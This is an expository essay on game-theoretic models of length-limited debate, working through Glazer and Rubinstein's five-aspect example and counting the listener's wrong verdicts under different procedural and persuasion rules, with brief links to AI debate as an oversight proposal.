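# Limits on the length of a debate and the reliability of the listener's verdict

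## The listener's problem and the five-aspect example

In economics and computer science, a debate has three participants. Two debaters know the facts and argue for opposite answers to a question, and a listener who knows less decides between them. Economists have modelled such debates since at least the early 1990s, mostly to find out which rules of argument lead the listener to the right answer. Computer scientists took up the subject after *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. In nearly every version, the listener can hear or check only part of what the debaters know, so some verdicts may be wrong. How many depends on the rules of the debate and on how the listener interprets what the debaters showed and left out.

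*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), the paper behind much of the economic work, gives an everyday example. Two television channels run fixed schedules on the five weekdays, and two friends disagree about which channel is better. A respected expert has written a report for each weekday naming the better channel that day. Both friends have all five reports. A third person must settle the disagreement but has seen none of the reports and has time for only two. The friend who prefers channel A opens with Tuesday's report, which favours A. Wednesday's and Thursday's reports both favour B, but the other friend can show only one of them.

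Whichever report the second friend picks, the listener ends up with one report on each side and three unseen, so counting reports doesn't settle anything. The example is interesting mainly because the listener can still ask why the friends picked those two reports out of five.

The question arises because the friends want to win. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, illustrate this with a ten-voter election. Somebody who knows the views of all ten mentions three who support candidate A. In a friendly conversation this is decent evidence that A will win, because the speaker presumably picked three people who represent the majority. The same remark is weak evidence from someone who would argue for A regardless of the truth, because that speaker could name three supporters even if A were going to lose seven to three.

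### The five-aspect model

Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 model simplifies the television dispute enough to work through by hand. A *listener* (the "judge" in work on AI debate) must choose one of two verdicts. Of the two *debaters*, debater 1 wants verdict 1 and debater 2 wants verdict 2, whatever the truth is. The right verdict depends on five *aspects*, facts that each support one side or the other. In the television case, an aspect is what the expert found for one day.

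A *state* specifies which debater each of the five aspects supports. In the state (1, 1, 2, 2, 1), for example, aspects 1, 2 and 5 support debater 1, while aspects 3 and 4 support debater 2. Both debaters know the state, but the listener does not. The correct verdict is for the debater supported by at least three aspects, which is debater 1 in this example. Ties are impossible because the number of aspects is odd.

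In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later expository note on the same model, Glazer and Rubinstein assume that each aspect is equally likely to support either side, independently of the others. This gives 2⁵ = 32 states, each with probability 1/32.

| Aspects supporting debater 1 | Number of states | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
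| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

Twenty of the 32 states are three-to-two splits, so the typical dispute in this model is close. The model is therefore a fairly hard test for a listener who sees only two aspects.

The days are independent, so Tuesday's result carries no information about Wednesday's, and no day weighs more than another. Anything the listener learns from an argument beyond the single aspect it proves must therefore come from the debater's decision to show that aspect and leave the others out. In a richer dispute, where the facts are related, it would be hard to separate what the listener learns from that decision from what the proven aspect itself implies about the others.

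Glazer and Rubinstein use five aspects because three are too few for a debate, which they wanted to include at least two arguments. With three aspects, the best arrangement lets one speaker win by proving two of them, and the other never needs to speak. Five is the next odd number. They present the result as an example that brings out the logic of debate rules, and they say they are not offering a general theory.

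### What the debaters may do

In an *argument*, a debater claims that one aspect, such as aspect 4, supports their side and proves it. Glazer and Rubinstein make three assumptions about arguments.

- A debater can do nothing except show aspects. Shouting has no effect, and neither does an unproven remark about what the other aspects would reveal.
- A debater cannot lie. The expository note offers two readings of this: either debaters hate lying (or fear getting caught), or an argument requires hard evidence that puts the matter beyond doubt.
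- A debater cannot show an aspect that supports the opponent.

In the state (1, 1, 2, 2, 1), debater 1 can show aspect 1, 2 or 5, and debater 2 can show aspect 3 or 4. A debater who must speak but has nothing to show loses.

Under these assumptions, a debater with a bad case can mislead the listener only by choosing which true things to say and which to leave out. This describes a dispute over documents or test results reasonably well, but it fits less well where an argument is a long piece of reasoning that could contain a hidden error. The results also depend heavily on these assumptions. Glazer and Rubinstein note that rules that produce no mistakes are possible if debaters may also make unproven claims or concede points to the other side.

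The listener (or whoever designs the debate) chooses a *procedural rule* and a *persuasion rule*. The procedural rule sets who may speak, in what order and how often. If there is room for two arguments, one debater might show both, each might show one at the same time, or one might speak first and the other reply. The persuasion rule turns the arguments into a verdict. For example, it might say that debater 1 wins by showing any two aspects, or that a reply about the next weekday defeats the opening argument and any other reply fails. A persuasion rule may depend on anything the listener has observed, including which aspect a debater used to answer a given argument. The model therefore allows the second example, even though it looks arbitrary because Wednesday is no more important than Thursday.

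Once both rules are fixed, each state gives the debaters a different game, because the available arguments differ. All of these games are zero-sum, which means that whatever one player gains the other loses. The *value* of such a game is the average result when both players play as well as they can. Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that every pair of equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game yields this same value. In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. We can therefore speak of *the* outcome that a pair of rules produces in a given state, without guessing which of several good strategies the debaters will pick.

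A *mistake* is a state in which this outcome differs from the verdict a fully informed listener would give. When the debaters speak simultaneously, good play sometimes means choosing an argument at random. The verdict can then be wrong half the time, in which case the state counts as half a mistake. Dividing the number of mistakes by 32 gives the probability of a wrong verdict. A listener who ignored the debaters and always chose verdict 1 would make 16 mistakes.

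All mistakes count equally here, so ruling against a side that has all five aspects is no worse than ruling against a side that has three. Glazer and Rubinstein admit in the expository note that the first mistake often feels worse. The simplification is harmless for measuring how often the listener errs, but it would matter to anyone who cared more about large mistakes than small ones.

The last term to define is *commitment*, the listener's ability to announce a persuasion rule beforehand and keep to it. The basic model assumes commitment, so the listener isn't a player, and the debaters choose their arguments knowing the rule and that the listener will apply it. Without commitment, a listener who has heard the arguments and worked out the debaters' strategies might conclude that the rule's verdict is probably wrong, and might want to drop the rule. Debaters who expected this would argue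 differently from the start, and a rule that works well under commitment could stop working.

### Why there is a limit, and what it limits

The listener's problem is hard only because the debate is limited. With time for three arguments, one debater could prove a majority. Glazer and Rubinstein's expository note lists three sources of the limit: the length of the debate, the cost of bringing hard evidence, and the difficulty of processing information.

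Courts provide examples of the first two. Under the US Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026), each side normally gets half an hour of oral argument, and "additional time is rarely accorded". A brief on the merits may run to 13,000 words and a reply brief to 6,000. Trial judges can also limit the evidence. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]* cites a 1993 North Carolina case in which the judge let the defendant call only eight character witnesses, and the appeal court found no abuse of discretion. Outside court, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, describe an employer who has time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous bosses, and a medical investigator for whom verifying a second procedure would cost too much.

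The main worry in AI debate is the listener's limited capacity. Irving and colleagues point out that a question may be too large to show to a person, such as one about a ten-gigapixel image of the sky or the contents of the whole internet. The debaters then have to pick out small pieces for the judge to look at. Human attention is limited even when the material is readable, which is why Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, focus on reducing the judge's effort.

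"Limited debate" can therefore mean several things, and the models differ in which one they have in mind.

The five-aspect model limits the number of arguments, so the debaters can show only two aspects between them. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper has a version with a single speaker who may show at most *m* of the five.

A round is an exchange in which each debater gets a turn. Kovařík and Carey study a debate of *N* rounds in which each debater reveals one "feature" (their word for an aspect) per round, so the judge needs the patience for 2*N* pieces of evidence. The number of arguments doesn't determine the number of rounds. One speaker showing two aspects makes as many arguments as two speakers showing one each, but a debater can respond to the other only when both speak.

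A debate can limit how much information each argument reveals. An argument may reveal only part of an aspect, such as the city a person lives in but not the address. In one of Kovařík and Carey's models, each feature is a number between 0 and 1, and an argument reveals one binary digit of it. If the number is 0.75, the judge learns from the first digit only that it is at least one half. Word limits are a rougher, practical equivalent. In the experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters had both a limit of three rounds and a maximum number of words per argument.

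Some models limit or count what the listener checks rather than what the speakers say. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model, a speaker can say anything about two aspects, and the listener can then check at most one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the bits that the judge inspects, in the transcript or in the facts themselves, and set no cap on how much the debaters write. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues count the queries that a debate makes to human judgment. In their running example, which resembles a larger version of the five-aspect question, a claim in a research paper counts as justified if a majority of the published papers in the area are correct and support it.

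A limit on checks changes the problem more than the other limits do. The debaters may now make claims without proof, so we must drop the assumption that nobody can lie. But a debater can also say far more than the listener could verify, and the opponent can point to the part that is false. A theorem that a listener needs very few checks is therefore compatible with a theorem that a listener who hears very few arguments must sometimes err.

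In the five-aspect model, the accuracy lost to a limit can be measured exactly by counting the states, out of 32, in which the listener reaches the wrong verdict. With only two arguments, even the best rules leave some mistakes. It is less obvious what determines their number. The size of the limit clearly matters, but two debates with the same limit can differ in who speaks first, which replies the listener accepts, and whether the listener draws any conclusion from evidence a debater chose not to show.

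## Why a listener with unlimited time can get the right answer

In this section, the limit is on the number of arguments. If the debate allows three, the listener can settle the five-aspect dispute without error by asking debater 1 to show three supporting aspects. Debater 1 wins by showing them and loses otherwise. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this demand in their 2001 paper only to rule it out as too long. It is still useful to examine because each step depends on an assumption that can fail.

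In 16 of the 32 states, at least three aspects support debater 1. Debater 1 knows which they are, can prove each one and wants to win, so debater 1 shows three and rightly wins. In the other 16 states, at most two aspects support debater 1. Debater 1 cannot lie, so debater 1 cannot show three and rightly loses. In the state (1, 1, 2, 2, 2), for example, debater 1 has to stop after aspects 1 and 2.

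Debater 2 doesn't need to speak. If debater 1 can't produce a third aspect, at least three aspects must support debater 2, and the listener can infer this without seeing any of them. The listener would also make no mistakes if they asked debater 2 for three aspects instead, so neither side gains or loses from bearing the burden of proof.

The same demand works for any odd number of aspects *n*. The debater must show (*n* + 1)/2 of them, such as 51 out of 101. Only a debater with a majority can show that many, and the remaining aspects are too few to reverse it. The listener still has to hear just over half of the state, which becomes impractical in a large dispute.

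In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model, the evidence a speaker can present depends on the state. The listener can avoid all mistakes if and only if, in every state where the speaker should win, the speaker can present some evidence that is unavailable in every state where the speaker should lose. The listener then accepts only such evidence. If a state where the speaker should win offers no such evidence, the listener must either accept evidence that an undeserving speaker could also present or reject a deserving speaker.

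This condition requires proof from only one side. Someone who says that a computer program contains an error can point to the faulty line, while someone who says that it contains none would have to go through the whole program. A listener who can check only a short proof should therefore ask for one from the person who says there is an error.

### A higher limit cannot hurt a committed listener

Suppose the listener has found the best persuasion rule for a limit of *m* arguments, and the limit then rises to *m* + 1. The listener can announce the old rule and add that any debater who goes beyond the old limit loses. Neither debater gains from using the extra argument, so their best play and the verdict in each state stay the same. The best rule under the new limit must therefore be at least as good as the old one. It is not always better. In the five-aspect dispute, the listener already avoids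 all mistakes by demanding three arguments, so allowing a fourth doesn't help.

The proof requires the limit to be a maximum, as it is in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper, rather than a quota. If debater 1 had to show exactly four supporting aspects or lose, the listener would reach the wrong verdict in all ten states with exactly three.

A listener who cannot commit to disregarding extra evidence may also be unable to keep the old rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this problem doesn't arise in finite cases with a single speaker and two possible verdicts. In those cases, the listener would be willing to follow any optimal rule even after hearing the evidence, provided the speaker behaves suitably.

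With three possible actions, a listener who commits to a rule in advance can do better than one who is free to reconsider. Suppose the first of two states has probability 0.4 and the second 0.6. The speaker can send signal 1 in either state, but signal 2 only in the second. The listener gains 1 for taking the action that matches the state, loses 1 for taking the other state's action, and gets 0 from a third, neutral action. The speaker always likes action 1 best and the neutral action least. A committed listener answers signal 2 with action 2 and signal 1 with the neutral action, for an average payoff of 0.6. Under this rule the speaker sends signal 1 only in the first state, so a listener free to reconsider would switch to action 1. A speaker who expects this sends signal 1 in both states, and the listener's average payoff falls to 0.2.

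When the listener cannot commit in advance, the length of the debate can also change what the speaker gets. *Long Persuasion Games* studies an expert with certifiable information and includes an example in which the expert does better with several stages of talk than with a single statement, whatever the truth is. The listener doesn't necessarily lose as a result, but the proof above doesn't rule out a loss in this case.

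### Scepticism and competition as substitutes for commitment

Economists had studied provable information for some time before the five-aspect model, mostly without letting the listener commit in advance to a decision rule. In their models, a speaker reveals bad news because the listener is suspicious of silence. Suppose a seller can prove a product's grade, which runs from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 shows it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 shows it too, and the same reasoning applies down to the lowest grade. Economists call this *unravelling*. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) credits it to Grossman and to Milgrom, both in 1981, and says the key assumption is that the sender can prove any true claim.

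*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between speakers is also necessary. In its model, as summarised in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), each party names a set of possibilities that must include the true one. A party can therefore be vague but can't lie. For example, a seller with a grade of 8 may say "at least 6" but not "at least 9". A sceptical listener assumes the worst possibility that the statement allows.

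Milgrom and Roberts find that a strategically sophisticated listener who knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need them to compete. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the listener is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings the listener needs both competition and scepticism.

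The five-aspect dispute shows what the second debater adds. Suppose that only debater 1 may speak, the listener has not committed to a rule in advance, and the listener rules for debater 1 when the two verdicts seem equally likely. Debater 1 could then stay silent in every state. The listener would learn nothing from the silence and would always rule for debater 1, which would be wrong in 16 states. Debater 1 would have no reason to speak, and the listener would have no reason to rule differently.

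A second debater with time for three arguments breaks this arrangement by showing a majority whenever there is one to show. Exactly one of the two debaters can always do so. The listener therefore needs neither commitment nor any theory about silence, only the ability to count to three. (Kovařík and Carey prove a related result for listeners who take arguments at face value, provided that the debate is long enough.)

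Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) reach the same conclusion in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* for a state that can be any point on a line. The listener wants one verdict when the state is above zero and the other when it is below, and is indifferent at zero. Two speakers with opposite biases can each prove the exact state at no cost. The verdict is then right in every equilibrium, because otherwise the speaker who prefers the right verdict would prove the state. With one speaker, some equilibria can contain mistakes, but only in states where the speaker and the listener want different verdicts.

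Even a listener with plenty of time may learn less when speakers have few ways to produce evidence. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that speakers with directly opposed interests typically reveal all the information. But when they can choose only from a very limited set of independent experiments, competition can leave the listener with strictly less.

Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, show that full revelation is possible even when speakers have a very limited ability to prove their claims. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, look for ways to draw conclusions that remain correct even when the listener knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. In their model, several informed speakers send messages in sequence. If the listener knows only that the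 speakers have conflicting preferences over the decision, surprisingly little provability is enough, because any mistaken conclusion gives some speaker a reason to correct it. In a simple version of the five-aspect dispute, debater 1 claims three aspects without proof, and debater 2 needs to disprove only one.

### When the assumptions fail

The demand for three assumes that every aspect is provable, that the debater has the proof, that the proof is genuine, and that three is the right number. More time helps when some of these assumptions fail, but not when others do.

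If debaters can only make unproven statements, extra time doesn't help the listener. Every statement is available in every state, and the debaters' aims never change, so they play the same game in all 32 states. Whatever rule the listener uses, debater 1 wins with the same probability *p* in each state. Debater 1 should win in 16 states and lose in 16, so the expected number of mistakes is 16(1 − *p*) + 16*p* = 16, as many as if nobody had spoken. Sanesi and Vaccari find that costless talk can be useful in their model, but their speakers agree with the listener in sufficiently extreme states, whereas each debater here wants a fixed verdict whatever the state.

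Even with unlimited time, the listener will make mistakes if one aspect is unprovable. Suppose nobody can prove anything about aspect 5. In 12 states the other four aspects split two against two, so aspect 5 decides the answer. These states form six pairs that differ only in aspect 5. The debaters can do the same things in both states of a pair, so every rule makes one mistake per pair, or six in all. Lipman and Seppi's result does not help here, because neither debater could correct a false claim about aspect 5.

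A different problem arises when an aspect is provable in principle but the debater may not have the proof. If the debater doesn't produce one, the listener cannot tell whether the case is weak or the proof is just missing. Suppose that for each aspect, the debater it supports has the proof with probability 0.9, independently of the other aspects. With exactly three supporting aspects, debater 1 can meet the demand only 73% of the time (0.9³). Adding the smaller chances of failure with four or five supporting aspects gives about 3.0 expected mistakes out of 32, all against debater 1.

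More speaking time now helps a little. If both debaters show everything they have and the listener counts the evidence on each side, tossing a coin for ties, the expected number of mistakes falls to about 2.5. The remaining mistakes come from missing evidence. More speaking time would not recover it, but time to search for the documents might.

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studies this difficulty in a model where an arbitrator must decide how much compensation one party owes another. Each party may have proof that the right amount lies above or below various sums. The arbitrator cannot verify how much either party knows, so the unravelling argument fails. In the equilibrium Shin describes, each party shows only the evidence that favours it, and the arbitrator follows a simple rule based on how likely the different amounts were to begin with.

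Hearing both sides can still be the better procedure. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares this adversarial procedure with an investigation by the arbitrator alone. The adversarial procedure is strictly superior even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof effectively.

In Jiang's model, a hedge fund manager shows investors a trading record from before the fund opened to them, and can leave out the early weeks. Investors do not know when trading began, so a record of any length may omit an earlier run of bad weeks. A longer record somewhat reduces this suspicion, because a manager with a short history cannot produce one, but never removes it entirely. When several starting dates give the same best balance of good weeks over bad, the manager's disclosure goes back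 at least to the earliest of them.

Forgery can make a higher limit useful. Suppose that debater 1 can forge one supporting report and the listener knows it. If the listener demands three reports, debater 1 can now wrongly win in the ten states with exactly two supporting aspects. If the limit allows four arguments, the listener can demand four, and debater 1 succeeds only with at least three genuine ones. This removes the mistakes, but a debater with exactly three genuine reports has to forge a fourth to win. The listener must also know how much forgery is possible. If debater 1 can't forge any reports, demanding four makes debater 1 wrongly lose in the ten states with exactly three supporting aspects. If debater 1 can forge any number of reports, the reports are no better than unproven statements.

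Sanesi and Vaccari find a similar pattern when false reports cost more the further they are from the truth. A single speaker exaggerates even in some states where the truth would justify the verdict the speaker wants, because the listener discounts modest claims. A listener who is sceptical enough can still get almost full information. When there is a second speaker with the opposite bias, both report truthfully in states far from the listener's threshold but sometimes lie in states near it. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, shows that fully revealing equilibria exist in such contests but are not plausible. In Sanesi and Vaccari's comparison, adding a second speaker reliably helps when lying costs that speaker enough. Extra time would help here if the listener used it to make false reports harder to produce, not merely to collect more reports.

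The last assumption is that the listener knows how much proof is enough. When the right number of aspects to demand from an honest debater is three, demanding either two or four causes ten mistakes. If the listener's only problem is not knowing how many aspects exist, more time solves it, because both debaters can show everything they have and the listener can compare the totals without a threshold.

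If the dispute is about how much each aspect matters, more time for arguments doesn't help. Suppose Friday's television should count three times as much as any other day's. A channel that is better on Friday and one other day deserves to win, even though only two of the five reports favor it. A listener who weighs all days equally reaches the wrong verdict in eight of the 32 states, even after reading every report.

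## What is lost when only two arguments are allowed

A limit of three arguments lets the listener settle the five-aspect dispute without error. With a limit of two, neither debater can prove a majority, and some mistakes are unavoidable. How many depends on the procedural rule. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the best persuasion rule under each of three procedures, and readers can redo the counts by hand.

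It is easiest to name a state by the aspects that support debater 1, so {1, 2, 5} is the state (1, 1, 2, 2, 1). Debater 1 should win whenever the braces hold at least three numbers. Ten of these states are triples, with exactly three. If debater 1 wins with two aspects or fewer, call it a wrongful win, and if debater 1 loses with three or more, a wrongful loss. (Chevaleyre and Maudet, in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, call these minority and majority errors.)

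### One speaker shows two aspects

If only debater 1 speaks, the persuasion rule is a list of accepted pairs, and debater 1 wins by showing any pair on the list.

The obvious list contains all ten pairs of aspects. Debater 1 then wins whenever that is the right verdict, but also wins in the ten states with exactly two supporting aspects. The verdict is therefore wrong in 10 of the 32 states, or 31%.

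A stricter listener accepts only pairs of neighbouring aspects: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. This leaves four wrongful wins, one for each accepted pair. It also creates a wrongful loss in {1, 3, 5}, where debater 1 has a majority but no two neighbouring aspects, making five errors in total. Treating aspects 5 and 1 as neighbours too, as on a circle, removes the wrongful loss but adds a wrongful win in {1, 5}, so the total stays at five.

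The best list of accepted pairs contains every pair of aspects within the group {1, 2, 3} or within the group {4, 5}. In the television dispute, the friend would have to show two reports from Monday to Wednesday, or both Thursday's and Friday's. Any three aspects include two from the same group, so a debater with a majority always has an accepted pair. The listener errs only in the four states where debater 1 has an accepted pair and nothing else.

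| Accepted pairs | Wrongful wins | Wrongful losses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two aspects | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Neighbours on a line | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Neighbours on a circle | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Pairs within {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The grouping does not depend on how much the aspects matter. Glazer and Rubinstein note in their 2006 paper that the grouping would seem natural if the aspects were facts about Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward. Facts about two people of the same sex would then persuade the listener, but facts about a man and a woman would not.

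Under this rule, debater 1 wins in 20 states and deserves to win in 16 of them. A verdict for debater 1 is therefore right 80% of the time, and a verdict for debater 2 is always right. A listener who prefers errors that favor debater 2 can make debater 2 the speaker.

To see that no list does better, let *p* be the number of accepted pairs. Each accepted pair causes one wrongful win, in the state that contains only that pair. Each triple without an accepted pair causes a wrongful loss. A given pair belongs to exactly three triples; {1, 2}, for example, belongs to {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. The accepted pairs therefore take care of at most 3*p* of the ten triples, and the number of mistakes is at least

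*p* + (10 − 3*p*) = 10 − 2*p*.

With zero, one, two or three accepted pairs, there are at least 10, 8, 6 or 4 mistakes, respectively. With four or more, there are at least four wrongful wins. Letting debater 1 win with a single aspect doesn't help either. If aspect 1 were enough, debater 1 would wrongly win in {1} and in the four pairs that contain aspect 1, making at least five mistakes.

Three pairs cannot get down to 4. They would have to cover nine different triples, but two pairs that share an aspect also share a triple, and three pairs that share no aspects would need six aspects. So every best list has exactly four pairs and covers all the triples.

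The same result can be derived with graph theory. The five aspects can be drawn as points, with a line between two points when the listener *rejects* that pair. To avoid wrongful losses, the listener must accept at least one pair among any three points, so the drawing contains no triangle. *A Note on Turán Numbers and the Erdős-Stone-Simonovits Theorem* (2025) states and proves Mantel's 1907 theorem that a triangle-free graph with *n* points has at most *n*²/4 lines. For five points this is 6.25, so the listener can reject at most six of the ten pairs and must accept at least four.

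Mantel's result is the simplest case of Turán's theorem of 1941, which covers larger groups of mutually joined points. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) proves Turán's theorem by the same switch between joined and unjoined pairs. The only triangle-free drawing with six lines joins each point in a group of three to each point in a group of two. The accepted pairs are then the ones inside the groups, so the best list is unique apart from the numbering of the aspects. The theorem alone covers only lists without wrongful losses, so the count with *p* is still needed to rule out a list with a few of them.

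### Both debaters speak at once

In a simultaneous debate, each debater shows one aspect without knowing which one the other will show. The persuasion rule is a table that lists the winner for each of the 20 possible combinations.

Glazer and Rubinstein again place the aspects on a circle. Debater 2 wins by showing a neighbour of the aspect debater 1 shows, and otherwise debater 1 wins. If debater 1 has three aspects in a row, such as {1, 2, 3}, he can win by showing the middle one, because debater 2 has neither neighbour. If debater 1 has only two aspects that are not neighbours, such as {1, 3}, debater 2 can win by showing aspect 2, which is next to both.

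Mistakes arise in states like {1, 2}, where debater 1 has aspects 1 and 2 and debater 2 has aspects 3, 4 and 5. Aspect 1 beats 3 but loses to 5, while aspect 2 beats 5 but loses to 3. Each debater wants to guess the other's choice and avoid having their own guessed, so both choose at random. Debater 1 wins half the time but should never win, which counts as half a mistake. In {1, 2, 4}, debater 1 also wins half the time but should always win, which is again half a mistake. There are five states of each kind, so the total is 10 × ½ = 5 mistakes.

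Half-mistakes are hard to avoid in the 20 three-to-two states. If the deserving debater has an argument that beats both of the opponent's aspects, the verdict is certainly right. Otherwise, the opponent can choose between the two aspects by tossing a coin, and any argument the deserving debater makes will lose at least half the time.

Glazer and Rubinstein state that the minimum number of mistakes in a simultaneous debate is 5. This is slightly too high, because the following table, which is not theirs, results in only 4.5.

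| Debater 1 shows | Debater 2 wins by showing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 or 5 |
| 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 5 | anything |

Debater 1 is certain to win wrongly in state {1, 3} by showing aspect 1, and in state {2, 4} by showing aspect 2. In five more states, {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 5}, the outcome depends on a guess, so the verdict is wrong with probability ½. The verdict is right in the other 25 states, so the error probabilities add up to 2 + 5 × ½ = 4½.

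The error is in the proof that no table can make fewer than 5 mistakes, which is easiest to follow in Glazer and Rubinstein's draft of May 2000. The proof starts with half a mistake in each three-to-two state, ten mistakes in all, and calculates how many of these a table can avoid. The debaters have ten possible arguments, five each, and each of the table's 20 entries is a victory for one of these arguments.

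- An argument that beats all four opposing aspects causes five mistakes by itself, so a good table has none.
- An argument that beats three makes the verdict certainly right in three states, which saves one and a half mistakes. It also gives its owner a certain but undeserved win in one state, which turns half a mistake into a whole one. The net saving is one.
- An argument that beats two saves half a mistake, and one that beats a single aspect saves nothing.

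An argument with *k* victories thus saves at most (*k* − 1)/2 mistakes when *k* is 1, 2 or 3. If all ten arguments have at least one victory, they save at most (20 − 10)/2 = 5 in total, which leaves five mistakes. The published proof gets 5 in every case because it counts the undeserved certain win as one and a half mistakes instead of one. With the correct count, having one argument that never wins, such as debater 1's aspect 5 in the table above, reduces the number of mistakes because the other arguments then share more victories. A second such argument doesn't help, since the remaining ones would secure some of the same states twice. The minimum is therefore 4½ mistakes.

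The correction doesn't change the ranking of the procedures. Having the debaters speak at the same time is still worse than letting one of them show two well-chosen aspects.

### One debater opens and the other replies

In a sequential debate, debater 1 shows one aspect, and debater 2 sees it before showing one. Glazer and Rubinstein give a rule for this debate under which the listener makes only three mistakes.

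| Debater 1 opens with | Debater 2 wins by replying with | Debater 1 wins by this opening when holding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | {1, 2} |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | {2, 3, 5} |
| 3 | 4 | {3, 4} |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | {2, 4, 5} |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | {1, 4, 5} |

In the second row, debater 1 opens with aspect 2. Debater 2 will win by showing aspect 3 or aspect 5 if either supports debater 2, so the opening succeeds only if both support debater 1. To win this way, debater 1 needs the support of three aspects, although the listener sees at most two. A single speaker who shows two aspects never faces this test, because the listener cannot check the third.

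Debater 1 wins in exactly those states that contain one of the five sets in the last column. The pair {1, 2} takes care of three triples, {3, 4} takes care of three others, and the three remaining sets are triples themselves. That makes nine of the ten. The verdict is wrong in three states:

- (1, 1, 2, 2, 2), where debater 1 wrongly wins by opening with aspect 1;
- (2, 2, 1, 1, 2), where debater 1 wrongly wins by opening with aspect 3;
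- (1, 2, 1, 2, 1), where debater 1 wrongly loses, because aspect 2 answers an opening with 1, and aspect 4 answers an opening with 3 or 5.

No other rule can make only two mistakes. Debater 1 has five openings, and each comes with one set of aspects that makes it succeed. A set of one aspect would cause five mistakes, as before, so suppose *p* of the sets are pairs and the rest are larger. Each pair causes one wrongful win and covers at most three triples, while each of the other 5 − *p* sets covers at most one. Together they cover at most 3*p* + (5 − *p*) = 5 + 2*p* of the ten triples, so at least 5 − 2*p* triples become wrongful losses. With no pairs there are at least five mistakes, with one pair at least 1 + 3 = 4, and with two pairs at least 2 + 1 = 3. Three or more pairs cause at least three wrongful wins.

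The listener has some choice about which three mistakes to make. Suppose the only winning reply to aspect 4 is 5, the winning replies to aspect 5 are 1 and 3, and the rest of the table stays the same. Debater 1 now wrongly wins in {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {4, 5} but never wrongly loses. (Under the original table, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 is a winning reply to the other, which violates what Glazer and Rubinstein call the debate consistency principle.)

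Glazer and Rubinstein also consider letting the first argument decide who speaks next. After some openings debater 2 replies, and after others debater 1 must show a second aspect. The minimum number of mistakes is again three. A single opening can now lead to two accepted pairs, such as {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which leaves four openings to cover one triple each. But the two pairs overlap in {1, 2, 3}, so together they cover only five triples. The pairs and the other four openings therefore cover nine of the ten triples, which leaves one wrongful loss in addition to the two wrongful wins.

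The number of openings limits the listener's accuracy, as another variant in the 2001 paper shows. In this variant, debater 1 may also concede an aspect, which means truthfully admitting that it supports debater 2. There are now ten openings, five claims and five concessions, which matches the number of triples. The aspects are again arranged in a circle. If debater 1 claims an aspect, debater 2 must answer with one of the next two. If debater 1 concedes an aspect, debater 2 must answer with the one before it or one of the next two. Claiming aspect 1 then succeeds when debater 1 has {1, 2, 3}, and conceding aspect 1 succeeds when debater 1 has {2, 3, 5}. Each opening matches a different triple, and the listener makes no mistakes.

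### A reply helps only under a suitable rule

Allowing a reply is not enough to reduce the number of mistakes to three. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a listener who can describe the aspects only as members of a group of three, {1, 2, 3}, or a group of two, {4, 5}. Under this restriction, the best sequential rule requires debater 2 to answer an aspect with another from the same group. Debater 1 then wins only if all the aspects in one of the groups support him. He wins wrongly when only 4 and 5 support him, and loses wrongly in each of the six cases where exactly two aspects from the larger group and one from the smaller support him. This makes seven mistakes, so the listener does better to hear only one speaker and require him to show two aspects from the same group, which leads to four.

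In their expository note, Glazer and Rubinstein consider other simple vocabularies. If the aspects stand in a line and debater 2 must reply with a neighbouring aspect, there are 5 mistakes. If the listener can only refer to one aspect ranking above another, the minimum is 10 mistakes. The best rule then requires debater 2 to reply with a higher-ranked aspect, so debater 1 wins exactly when the top aspect supports debater 1, regardless of the other four.

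Seven mistakes also result from a convention that sounds sensible. Debater 1 shows the first aspect in numerical order that supports debater 1, debater 2 replies with the next one that supports debater 2, and the listener assumes that any skipped aspect supports the other side. If the aspects shown or inferred are evenly divided, debater 1 wins. Debater 1 therefore wins whenever aspect 1 supports debater 1, which is wrong in five states. Debater 1 also wrongly wins in {2, 3} and wrongly loses in {2, 4, 5}, where debater 2 replies to aspect 2 with aspect 3 and the listener never learns about 4 and 5. Glazer and Rubinstein show that this convention is an equilibrium even if the listener is free to change the verdict after hearing both arguments.

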